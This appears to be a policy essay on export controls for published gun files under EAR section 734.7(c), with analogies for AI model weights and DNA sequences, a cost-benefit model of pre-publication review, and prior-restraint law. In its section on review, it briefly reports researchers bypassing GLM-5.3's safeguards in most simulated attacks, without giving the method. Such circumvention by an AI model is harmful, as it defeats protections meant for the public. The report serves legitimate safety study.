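Since May 2021, the EAR have continued to apply to files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, no matter who put them online or how many people have copies. For these files, it therefore does not matter whether a leak counts as publication. This exception, section 734.7(c), grew out of a dispute between the State Department and Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation that designs guns for people to make at home and publishes the files.

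### The Liberator files

US federal law lets people make a gun for their own use without a serial number. The only part of an AR-15 rifle that the law treats as a firearm is the lower receiver, to which the other parts attach. A hobbyist could buy an unfinished receiver and complete it with a drill press and some machining skill. Defense Distributed wanted to make that skill unnecessary, so from 2012 it posted files for 3D-printed gun parts and then for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol.

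Press reports in May 2013 put the Liberator's downloads at about 100,000 in two days, and an appeal judge later wrote of "hundreds of thousands". On 8 May the State Department told Defense Distributed that it might have released ITAR technical data without authorisation and should take the files down and apply for a ruling on them. The company complied, and the department took nearly two years to rule that most of the files needed a licence. Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, recorded that all the files were still available on sites such as The Pirate Bay.

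State restricted only the files that drove the Ghost Gunner, a desktop milling machine the company sold for finishing metal receivers. It did not restrict the machine or its manual. In the Marburg example, by contrast, the physical item needed a licence and the paper did not.

In 2015 Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued for permission to repost the old files and publish new ones, including milling files for AR-15 receivers. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have let them publish while the case went on.

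### Permanent harm against temporary harm

A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win the case, that it would suffer irreparable injury without the injunction, that this injury outweighs the harm to the other side, and that the injunction would not damage the public interest. The district court refused the injunction, and in September 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one. The majority assumed that the injury was irreparable, declined to consider who was likely to win, and decided the appeal on the balance of harms and the public interest.

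Davis, writing for the majority, compared the two mistakes the court could make. If it refused the injunction and the company later won, the company would have lost its constitutional rights "but only temporarily". If it granted the injunction and the company later lost, whatever the company had posted in the meantime would stay online "essentially forever" on foreign websites, so the preliminary order would in effect have been permanent for those files.

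The company replied that this was absurd because the files were already on The Pirate Bay. The majority answered that the injunction would also cover files nobody had yet seen, so most of the possible harm was still to come. That is a good reason to restrict the new files, but it gives almost no reason to keep the Liberator off the company's own website.

A larger problem is that the majority did not consider the merits. Nearly anything posted online is impossible to take back, so on this reasoning even a publisher who is almost certain to win would have to wait until the case ends whenever the government can point to a serious security interest. The publisher's loss is also irreversible, even if the restriction is temporary, because nobody can give back the years of silence. This is why courts usually treat a loss of free speech as irreparable even when it is short.

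Judge Edith Jones dissented from Davis's opinion. She noted that the company had already waited more than three years. She thought the court should have considered who was likely to win when it weighed the harms, and she expected the company to win. She read "export" to mean sending goods to another country. If it also covered any disclosure that a foreigner might read, she argued, newspapers and libraries would be exporting too, and the ITAR's public-domain exclusion would make no sense. She also noted that in nearly forty years State had never enforced the rules against an internet posting.

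She also disputed how dangerous the files were. A design file does not direct a machine. The user needs software to translate it, a printer, materials and some know-how, such as how to treat certain Liberator parts with acetone. She concluded that the usefulness of such a file "differs only in degree from that of blueprints". Meanwhile, other people had posted designs online for six-shot and eight-shot printed handguns. The majority replied that the world was not yet full of people able to make untraceable guns with virtually no technical skill.

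The company asked the full court to rehear the case. In the Fifth Circuit's *On Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2017), five judges voted to rehear it, short of a majority. A dissent from the refusal complained that the panel had relied on "a mere assertion of a national security interest". The complaint seems fair, because the panel showed convincingly that the release would be permanent but accepted the government's claim about how much harm it would do.

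### From State to Commerce

In April 2018 the government was still telling the trial court that printed guns posed "unique threats to world peace", but later that month it settled with Defense Distributed. According to Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), the State Department agreed to modify the Munitions List temporarily, so that the company could distribute its files at once, and to issue a letter authorising publication. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued in Washington State to stop this. The company had the files online only briefly that summer before a Seattle judge suspended the arrangement. He set it aside in 2019.

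The government was also planning to move most non-automatic and semi-automatic firearms from the ITAR to the EAR. Because posting information online removes it from the EAR, the move would also have ended controls on posted gun files. BIS accepted that result in its 2018 proposal but changed its mind after receiving nearly 3,000 comments. The final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), kept the general definition of "published" and added an exception for gun files. BIS conceded that printed guns had no significant military usefulness, but it was concerned that easy, untraceable distribution would undercut efforts against arms trafficking and put guns in the hands of hostile groups.

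The states sued again because they preferred the State Department's stricter control. On 6 March 2020, three days before the new rules took effect, another Seattle judge ordered the government to keep the printable-gun files under the ITAR. A divided Ninth Circuit panel overturned that order on 27 April 2021. Courthouse News reported that the majority found courts have no authority to review these changes, so the panel did not decide whether Commerce's exception was adequate. Senator Markey's office published a letter from members of Congress urging President Biden to keep strict controls, but the transfer went ahead. BIS announced in *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles*, published in the Federal Register, that section 734.7(c) had applied to the files since 26 May 2021.

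The Los Angeles Times headline *U.S. court says ‘ghost gun’ plans can be posted online* (2021) oversimplified the change. State's approval was no longer necessary, but machine-ready files needed a Commerce licence instead. The headline was about right for ordinary gun drawings, which had needed approval before going online under State's view of the ITAR but did not need it under the EAR. So although section 734.7(c) is a restriction within the EAR, the transfer as a whole loosened the rules for people who post gun designs.

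### What section 734.7(c) covers

A file remains subject to the EAR after posting only if it meets every part of the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations:

- It is software or technology for producing a complete firearm, or a frame or receiver, under one of four export classifications. A file for a barrel alone does not qualify. Shotguns have separate classifications that the exception does not list, and fully automatic weapons and silencers are still under the ITAR.
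- Somebody has made it available by posting it on the internet.
- It is in an electronic format, "such as AMF or G-code". G-code is a list of commands that move a machine's tool, and AMF is a format that describes an object for 3D printing.
- It is ready for insertion into a computer-controlled machine tool, a 3D printer or other equipment that uses it to produce the frame, receiver or firearm.

The January 2020 text listed only classification 0A501, which then included ordinary rifles, pistols and revolvers. The April 2024 amendment added 0A506, 0A507 and 0A509, which BIS had created for semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic pistols and related parts. Many of these had previously come under 0A501, so the amendment mainly kept those guns within the exception when their numbers changed, rather than extending it to new ones.

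According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in its *FAQs for the Commerce Categories I-III (final rule)* (2021), anyone who wants to post such a file needs a licence first and cannot use any of the usual licence exceptions. BIS reviews applications under a policy of denial, its strictest review policy, on the ground that an open website releases the file to every embargoed country at once. The maximum criminal penalties are the same as under the ITAR.

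The alternative is to screen the people who download the file. A poster does not need a licence if they positively know that everyone downloading it is in the United States or Canada and is a national of either country (US permanent residents and certain protected people also qualify). Asking visitors to tick a box is not enough to establish this.

BIS also applies the exception to old files, which is as close as the EAR come to reversing a publication. A file that went online years earlier became subject to the EAR when jurisdiction passed to Commerce, however many people had downloaded it. If BIS licensed one person to post a file, anyone who wanted to repost it would need a separate licence.

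### The same pistol frame in three forms

Suppose a designer in Ohio has drawn the frame of a semi-automatic pistol and wants everyone to have it.

If the designer posts a G-code file that mills the frame from a block of metal, the posting meets every part of the definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would require a licence and would almost certainly refuse it. The designer may still mail the same file on a memory stick to an American in Texas, because BIS did not restrict transfers by hand or post within the country as long as no foreign person receives the file.

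A printed book of dimensioned drawings is outside the exception, because it is not posted on the internet and no machine can use it directly. BIS said that the rule would not restrict books or magazines. The designer could even print the G-code in the book without a licence, but a reader who typed it into a computer and posted it online would need one.

The rule is harder to apply to the design file. Suppose the designer posts a three-dimensional model of the frame, which a free program can turn into printer commands in a minute or two. Read strictly, the model is not "ready for insertion" into anything. But the Bureau of Industry and Security says the exception includes any file that software can convert into executable code "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation". On that view, the model needs a licence, but a rough model that a skilled user would have to finish does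 not.

A court might not accept BIS's view. The FAQs are only guidance, and in the preamble to the 2020 rule BIS defended the exception as limited to files ready for "direct insertion". In *Stagg*, Leval refused to let a State Department notice change an unambiguous regulation. But the rule's text gives BIS one good argument, because it names AMF as an example format. An AMF file describes an object's shape, which a program normally has to slice into layers before a printer can build it. If AMF counts as ready for insertion, it is hard to see why the similar STL format, common for printable guns, would not. Anyone unsure about a file can ask BIS to classify it.

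### Too narrow or too broad

In *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key*, written after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, the gun-control group Everytown argued that the exception was too easy to avoid. It cited the states' example of someone who posts design files next to a link to free conversion software, and added that a person could advertise files online and deliver them by email. Everytown wanted BIS to delete "ready for insertion" and to cover email and other ways of reaching foreign persons. Failing that, it asked for guidance saying that the existing wording applied to the printable-gun files in circulation.

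BIS chose to issue guidance. Its position on convertible files answers much of the first objection, if courts accept it. It pointed out that emailing a controlled file to a foreign national is already an export under the ordinary rules. It also warned that splitting a file into harmless-looking parts and supplying the rest later could count as evasion. None of this affects an American who emails a file to another American, because export control doesn't cover that.

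Free-speech critics argue that the rule is too restrictive. Some commenters on the 2018 proposal argued that books, videos and websites already describe firearms exhaustively, so controlling the information was neither practical nor justified. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Defense Distributed's lawyers Blackman and Flores (2026) describe the company's files as having technical, artistic and political content, and stress that making anything from them takes further software, materials and human judgement. A licence requirement with a policy of denial amounts to a ban for anyone who wants to reach an anonymous worldwide audience.

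BIS answers this criticism by saying that the files are functional, because they can cause a machine to make a gun, and that people remain free to discuss, draw and explain one. This defence is strongest for G-code and weakens as the rule moves towards design files, which people also use to study and modify a gun. Everytown's proposed deletion would close the evasion route, but it would also extend the exception to the blueprints that BIS had said it was leaving alone. Probably no wording could satisfy both groups of critics.

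### Whether it has worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the penalties in its answers on 3D printing but gives no count of licence applications or enforcement cases. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because few people would apply for a licence that BIS has said it will refuse, and a lack of prosecutions could mean either that people comply or that nobody is checking.

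The clearest sign of an effect is that Defense Distributed has screened the people who download from its site since 2020. It had posted files openly in 2013 and 2018, when, by its lawyers' account, millions of downloads followed. Section 734.7(c) cannot have caused the change, because in 2020 the Seattle order still kept the files under the ITAR. Export control as a whole seems to have led one prominent American publisher to replace open posting with screened downloads.

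The rule has not made the files scarce. The 2013 files stayed in circulation after they were taken down, and new designs come from people largely outside US jurisdiction. In 2020 a designer in Germany released the FGC-9, a semi-automatic carbine meant for countries where gun parts are hard to buy. A file of foreign origin that stays outside the United States is generally not subject to the EAR.

States have gone further than BIS. New Jersey's 2018 law makes it a crime to distribute, by any means, digital instructions that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a firearm, magazine or component, if the recipient is in New Jersey and has no manufacturer's licence. The law expressly covers design files, even if they are not machine-ready. The state raised the offence from the third to the second degree in 2022, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case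 to Supreme Court*. Defense Distributed now refuses New Jersey customers who lack the licence.

The company challenged that law in 2018, and the parties spent years litigating whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. On 12 February 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit upheld its dismissal. The court created a five-factor test, described in *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), for deciding when the First Amendment covers computer code, and the company had not alleged enough facts to pass it. The court ruled on the complaint before it and accepted that code can be protected speech, as Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* therefore goes too far in treating the ruling as confirmation that states may restrict such files.

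Two weeks later a federal court in Florida used the same test to deny temporary relief in another dispute, *CTRLPew v. Chiu*. Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court in August. According to the docket, U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), the Court asked New Jersey for a response, which the state filed on 25 November. At the start of December the justices had not said whether they would take the case. None of these cases tests section 734.7(c) itself. The injunction the company won in August 2026 against parts of a federal "ghost gun" rule does not test it either, because it concerned unfinished gun parts and not files, as TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) explains.

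### Borrowing the wording

A carve-out lets a regulator keep the general rule that publication ends control while naming the few exceptions. It need not amount to a ban, since the encryption carve-out requires little more than an email. A regulator can also adopt one quickly. Everytown pointed out that since 2018 BIS has not had to invite public comment before changing these rules.

The gun exception was easy to draft mainly because its subject was already well defined. US gun law had settled what a firearm, frame or receiver is, and BIS copied those concepts. An engineer can test whether a file is ready for a machine by loading it. The file also has only one product, so the definition does not need to mention the user's intentions. BIS regulated only posting on the internet, so the rule did not have to cover libraries and bookshops.

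Similar wording for AI models might cover "weights of a listed model, made available by posting on the internet, in a format ready to load into software that runs the model". The readiness test would work better for model weights than for gun files, because weights are of little use to a human reader and nobody would publish them as a book when there are billions of them.

The word "listed" is hard to apply to model weights because the same weights can write a school essay or help with a cyberattack, whereas a receiver file makes a receiver. A drafter would have to define the dangerous models by a stand-in such as the amount of computation used in training, as ECCN 4E091 did, or by results on a test of dangerous abilities. Computation is easy to specify but is a poor guide to what a model will do, and a test result can change when somebody trains the model further after release. A policy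 of denial would also block all of a model's harmless uses.

A rule limited to files that are ready to run would also miss files that need a simple conversion first. In 2023 the developers of Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA, released only the numerical differences between their weights and Meta's, to respect Meta's licence. The file was unusable on its own, but anyone who had LLaMA could add the two together to get Vicuna. The rule would cover such a release only if it included files that software can complete with minimal effort, a step BIS took for design files.

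For genetic sequences, a regulator could start from existing lists of dangerous viruses and toxins and control any sequence "ready for insertion" into a DNA synthesiser. But almost any correctly written sequence would meet that description, including those in ordinary journal articles and public databases. In biology the sequence is often the scientific result, so regulators have no equivalent of controlling only the G-code and leaving the drawings free.

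Exempting print would also defeat the purpose. The poliovirus genome is about 7,500 letters long, short enough to print on a few pages that anyone can scan. Small changes to a sequence may leave its function intact, so a list of exact sequences would be easy to evade, while a rule based on function might require laboratory work to apply. A synthesiser makes only DNA, and turning that DNA into a working virus can take considerable skill, so many sequences are more like Judge Jones's blueprint than a file that directs a machine to mill a receiver.

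## Estimating what control over a publication would achieve

The exception for gun files kept them under the law but did not make them scarce. A government that wants to use the same wording for AI models or genetic sequences, or to require any other review before publication, should first estimate how much harm the review would prevent and what burdens it would impose.

### When review is worth its cost

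Suppose an author is about to publish a paper, a design file or the weights of an AI model. The decision depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that the item is dangerous;
- H, the harm if a dangerous item becomes public;
- B, the benefit if the item becomes public, whether or not it is dangerous;
- c, the cost of a review, including whatever people lose while they wait for it;
- q, the chance that the same thing becomes public anyway, because someone else publishes it or steals the author's copy.

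Assume for now that a review always detects danger and never raises a false alarm, and that H is larger than B.

If the author publishes at once, the public gets the benefit B for certain and suffers the harm H with probability p, so the expected value is B − pH.

If a review comes first, the author still publishes a safe item, which contributes (1 − p)B. The author withholds a dangerous one, but with probability q it comes out anyway and brings both its benefit and its harm, which contributes pq(B − H). The review costs c in every case, so reviewing first is worth (1 − p)B + pq(B − H) − c. Subtracting the value of publishing at once leaves p(1 − q)(H − B) − c. Review therefore pays when

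p(1 − q)(H − B) > c

A review helps only if the item is dangerous and nobody else would release it. Its value is then the harm it prevents minus the benefit the public loses.

This example uses p = 0.02, H = $20 billion, B = $1 billion and c = $100 million. These and all other values used in the formula below are illustrative and do not describe any real release.

| Situation | Publish at once | Review first |
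|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would publish (q = 0) | $0.60 billion | $0.88 billion |
| Break-even (q ≈ 0.74) | $0.60 billion | $0.60 billion |
| Someone else very probably would (q = 0.9) | $0.60 billion | $0.54 billion |
| q = 0, and a release can be recalled after 5 percent of the harm | $0.96 billion | $0.88 billion |

The review costs 0.1 billion. With q = 0, it prevents an expected net loss of 0.38 billion. With q = 0.9, it prevents only a tenth of that, 0.038 billion, which is less than the review costs. The Liberator files were on The Pirate Bay throughout the litigation, so q was practically 1 and even a free review would have achieved almost nothing.

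A government can lower q by applying the same rule to more publishers. A rule that covered only American AI developers would leave q high, since some of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Withholding a result can raise q if the author announces that the result exists, because others in the field then know it is achievable.

### The value of waiting

The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on irreversibility. Suppose the author could recall every copy of a dangerous release after only 5 percent of the harm had occurred. Publishing first would gain 1 billion in the 98 percent of cases where the item is safe and lose 1 billion in the other 2 percent, counting no benefit from recalled items. The average gain would be about 0.96 billion, more than from reviewing first. This assumes that people would discover any danger through use, at no cost. If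 someone had to spend 0.1 billion looking for danger after publication, the gain would fall to 0.86 billion, slightly less than from reviewing first.

Economists worked out the general principle for decisions about land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) found that if development can't be undone and better information about its consequences will arrive later, the case for postponing it is stronger than average costs and benefits suggest. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) took the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no dislike of risk.

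An author who relied on averages in the example above would make the mistake Henry described. Publishing has an expected value of 0.60 billion and never publishing is worth nothing, so the author would publish. But if the author could first learn for free whether the item was dangerous, the expected value would be 0.98 billion. Economists call the difference of 0.38 billion quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. After publication, the same information is worth nothing to the author, who can no longer act on it.

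This argument depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That is only partly true for AI models. Outside researchers find flaws in open-weight models by working with the weights, so a developer who merely waits may learn little. It is better to give the model to a limited group of testers, who can produce much of the same information while the developer can still withhold the weights. Waiting is not always best even in theory. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

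### Marginal risk

H should include only the harm that the release would add. For AI models, this idea is called "marginal risk", meaning how far releasing a model's weights would raise or lower a particular risk, compared with closed models and other technology that people can already use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus in its favour.

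This correction can change whether a review is worth its cost. If attackers could already do $16 billion of the $20 billion in damage with existing tools, the release adds only $4 billion. The expected loss that a review could prevent then falls from $0.38 billion to $0.06 billion, which is less than the review costs. An estimate needs both marginal risk, which accounts for what is available today, and q, which accounts for what will become available later. It should not count the same rival model in both.

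*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the framework in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and the existing defences, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that research was insufficient to characterise the added risk of open models in areas such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with these baselines. It adds that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm will follow, partly because users can weaken a model's safety protections with further training.

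OpenAI made such a comparison before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed about as well. On that test, the release seems to have added little because anyone could already download similar models from other developers. The best models tested still scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

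### How long withholding helps

So far q has been the chance that someone else publishes, but when they publish matters too. Withholding a dangerous item helps until defences are ready or until someone else publishes, whichever comes first.

Suppose defenders need twelve months, and the harm and benefit of a dangerous item would build up evenly over that time. If a rival publishes after four months, withholding avoids a third of the net harm. One third then replaces (1 − q) in the formula, and the expected saving is about 0.127 billion, just above the cost of the review. If the rival publishes after three months, the expected saving is 0.095 billion, which is less than the review costs. But if defenders need only three months, a rival's release after four makes no difference, and the expected saving is the full 0.38 billion.

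For frontier AI models, the time until someone else publishes roughly corresponds to how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. This lag is usually measured by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on a leading Chinese open model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

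In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers hacking ability. That October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied Epoch's method to the newer GLM-5.3.

| Source | Ability | Open models compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
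| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo (best US model), same date | 177 days |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

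Most of these figures fall between three and seven months, but the trend is less clear. AISI's cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, whereas the general gap in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026.

Public tests may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on a software test that CAISI had kept private, so that no developer could have trained on it, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Measuring the lag in months can also hide a large difference in ability. When CAISI measured how far models could get in building attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Anthropic's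 Claude Mythos Preview, which came out about two months earlier, scored 57 percent.

These lags are useful to a developer at the closed frontier, who wants to know when others will release something as capable. A developer whose model is already the best open one needs to know instead when the next open model would match it. Raschka's figures put the leading US open model about three months behind the leading Chinese one, but that gap compares two models on a single day and is little help in predicting when the American developers will catch up.

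AISI describes the lag as "preparation time" for defenders. Anthropic used it that way in April 2026 by giving Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had similarly strong abilities. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the general sequence agrees with the independent measurements.

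After a flaw is found, defences are ready only when most users have installed the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, after a fix was published but before it reached users. For much of the world's software, preparing defences therefore probably takes longer than five months.

### How often someone else gets there

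Nobody tracks this kind of lag in most research, so the best evidence on q is the history of independent discovery. Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that historians had recorded thousands of cases in which scientists working separately made similar discoveries. Two sociologists had already listed about 150 in 1922. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) recounts Merton's proposal that a discovery made only once is the exception that needs explaining. The pattern continued in 2026, when two laboratories reached separate cryptographic findings.

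A long list of repeated discoveries doesn't show what share of all discoveries would have happened anyway, because it leaves out those that nobody repeated. The share is also easy to overestimate. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), 64 of the 80 papers checked counted as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. Only 34 of the 80, or 43 percent, had an independent counterpart. Even that is probably too high for science in general, because the researchers chose the papers while testing a way to detect such pairs.

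*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) searched a database of more than 40 million articles for rival breakthroughs. It selected 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced the earlier work they cited most, and grouped them by the work they displaced. Under Merton's model, which treated discoveries as independent chance events, very large groups would be extremely rare. The paper instead found a long tail, in which a few problems attract many rival solutions. It concludes that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions.

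The long tail is more useful than the conclusion for estimating q, because it implies that an average for all of science would be misleading and that q depends mainly on how many capable groups are working on the problem at hand. The method also provides little evidence about independence. The paper credits the double helix to Watson and Crick and, independently, to Franklin and Gosling, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data. A decision about publication should depend on the chance that someone else publishes before defenders are ready, rather than on whether the discovery is inevitable. Merton's cases include findings that someone repeated only years later, by which time defenders might have been ready.

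### Where the estimate breaks down

Nobody knows p for a new kind of model or experiment, but it is sometimes easier to calculate how high p would have to be for a review to be worthwhile. With the figures above, this threshold is about 0.5 percent if nobody else would publish, and about 5 percent if q is 0.9. Experts who can't agree on a number may still agree that an item is clearly above or below the threshold. If their estimates range from 0.1 to 10 percent, the comparison is inconclusive. There is still reason not to review everything, because p is so small for an ordinary paper that the burden of even a light review would exceed its benefit.

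When catastrophic outcomes are included, the decision can depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check. Suppose that one dangerous case in a thousand would cause 100 trillion dollars of damage. That possibility adds 2 billion dollars to the expected harm of publishing, five times the 0.4 billion from all the ordinary harm, and review would then be worth its cost even with q at 0.9. Anyone who wanted to block a publication could invent a figure similar to the one in a thousand used here. Requiring a specific account of how the catastrophe would happen, as the first step of the marginal-risk framework does, gives some protection against this, though it may exclude dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

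Under this method, a series of releases can also go out without review even though a single release with the same total effect would have been reviewed. Suppose ten successive models each add 2 billion to the possible harm and 0.1 billion to the benefit. Reviewing any one of them would save an expected 0.038 billion, less than the 0.1 billion a review costs, so all ten are released without review. Together they add up to the original example, in which a single review was worth its cost. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a test of marginal risk may never show a large increase. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point would show the total, but by then the earlier models could not be recalled. A regulator would have to consider the series before it began, for example by setting a ceiling on certain abilities.

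A real review catches only a share d of dangerous items and wrongly blocks a share f of safe ones, so its advantage over publishing at once becomes (1 − q)[pd(H − B) − (1 − p)fB] − c. With q = 0, a review that catches 70 percent of the dangerous items and blocks 10 percent of the safe ones has an advantage of only 0.07 billion, compared with 0.28 billion for a perfect review. If the same review blocked more than about 17 percent of the safe items, it would be worse than publishing at once. False alarms matter this much because 98 percent of the items in the example are safe.

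A review can also find a danger without removing it. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August 2026 that GLM-5.3 was so good at exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. After the release, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attacks. Two weeks was also far too little time for defenders to prepare.

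## Requiring a licence before publication

A review before publication prevents harm only if the author waits for the result and abides by it. Z.ai chose to hold GLM-5.3 back for two weeks, but it could have posted the model at once. Requiring a licence before publication removes that choice. The author has to submit the work to an official, who grants or refuses permission, and publishing without permission is an offence even if the work is harmless.

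An ordinary criminal law against dangerous publications lets the author publish first, and a prosecutor must then prove in court that the publication broke the law. A licensing requirement makes the author wait for permission, so an official who never answers has the same effect as one who refuses. Licensing suits information that can't be withdrawn once published, because a prosecution begins only after the copies have spread. The threat of prosecution deters some people beforehand, but not someone who is anonymous, abroad or willing to go to prison. Under US constitutional law, however, punishment after publication is far easier to justify than licensing.

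### The constitutional tests

The presumption against prior restraint applies to court orders against a single publication and to licensing rules for a whole class of publications, if they stop protected speech. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges close scandalous newspapers, but it suggested that a government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

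The government tried to use that kind of exception in 1971, when it asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Lawyers usually quote the standard from Justice Stewart, who voted against the ban because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat this as the general test for a ban on publishing AI research, although only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion. Under this test, the government must show more than that a publication is irreversible. Harm that is slow, or that depends on what several other people do next,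 is neither direct nor immediate.

Licensing schemes also have to meet procedural requirements, which come from a case about film censorship. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state censors. Maryland conceded that it would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction and set out three safeguards:

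- within a short, fixed time, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court;
- the censor has to prove that the law may suppress the film, so the exhibitor does not have to prove the opposite;
- the court must decide promptly, and any restraint before then may only preserve the existing situation.

The licensing standard must also be specific enough to limit the official's discretion. Courts have relaxed these demands for rules that apply regardless of what people say, such as a permit system for events in a park. How strictly the demands apply to technical information therefore depends largely on whether checking an item for danger counts as judging its content.

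### The ITAR approval rule

Until 1984, a note in the ITAR required approval for publishing technical data, even data developed without a government contract. The note put the burden of obtaining approval "on the person or company seeking publication", and a Defense Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still reproduced it. An engineer who designed a better missile fin at home would have needed permission to publish an article about it.

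The leading case on these rules, *United States v. Edler* (1978), concerned a private deal. Edler Industries, an American aerospace firm, had agreed to give a French company technical help with a tape-wrapping process. The State Department refused the export licences, Edler sent the information anyway, and a jury convicted the firm. The Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial because the trial court had read the rules too broadly. It held that the ITAR covered only data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the exporter must have known, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended a military use. Under this reading, the rules controlled the conduct of helping a foreign firm obtain arms and did not restrain protected speech.

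That reasoning does not cover someone who simply publishes. In May 1978, at the request of President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises executive agencies but cannot bind courts, considered private research on cryptography. *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography* concluded that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint without meaningful safeguards. The office thought the government might cure this by defining the licensing standards more precisely and taking on the burden of seeking prompt court review whenever it refused a licence. These are essentially the *Freedman* safeguards.

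State redrafted the rules without adopting the court-review procedure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) considered a licence requirement valid for an exporter who agrees to help a foreign firm, as Edler had, and probably valid for technical data in sales promotions. But the draft also covered people with no foreign connection who merely had reason to know that someone might take their data abroad and use it to make arms, such as a university lecturer or an engineer talking with foreign friends at home. The Justice Department said they differed from Edler by "the difference between conspiracy and assembly, incitement and informing". It concluded that the government could not require them to get a licence except in special circumstances, such as when someone passes military information to an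 adversary for immediate use.

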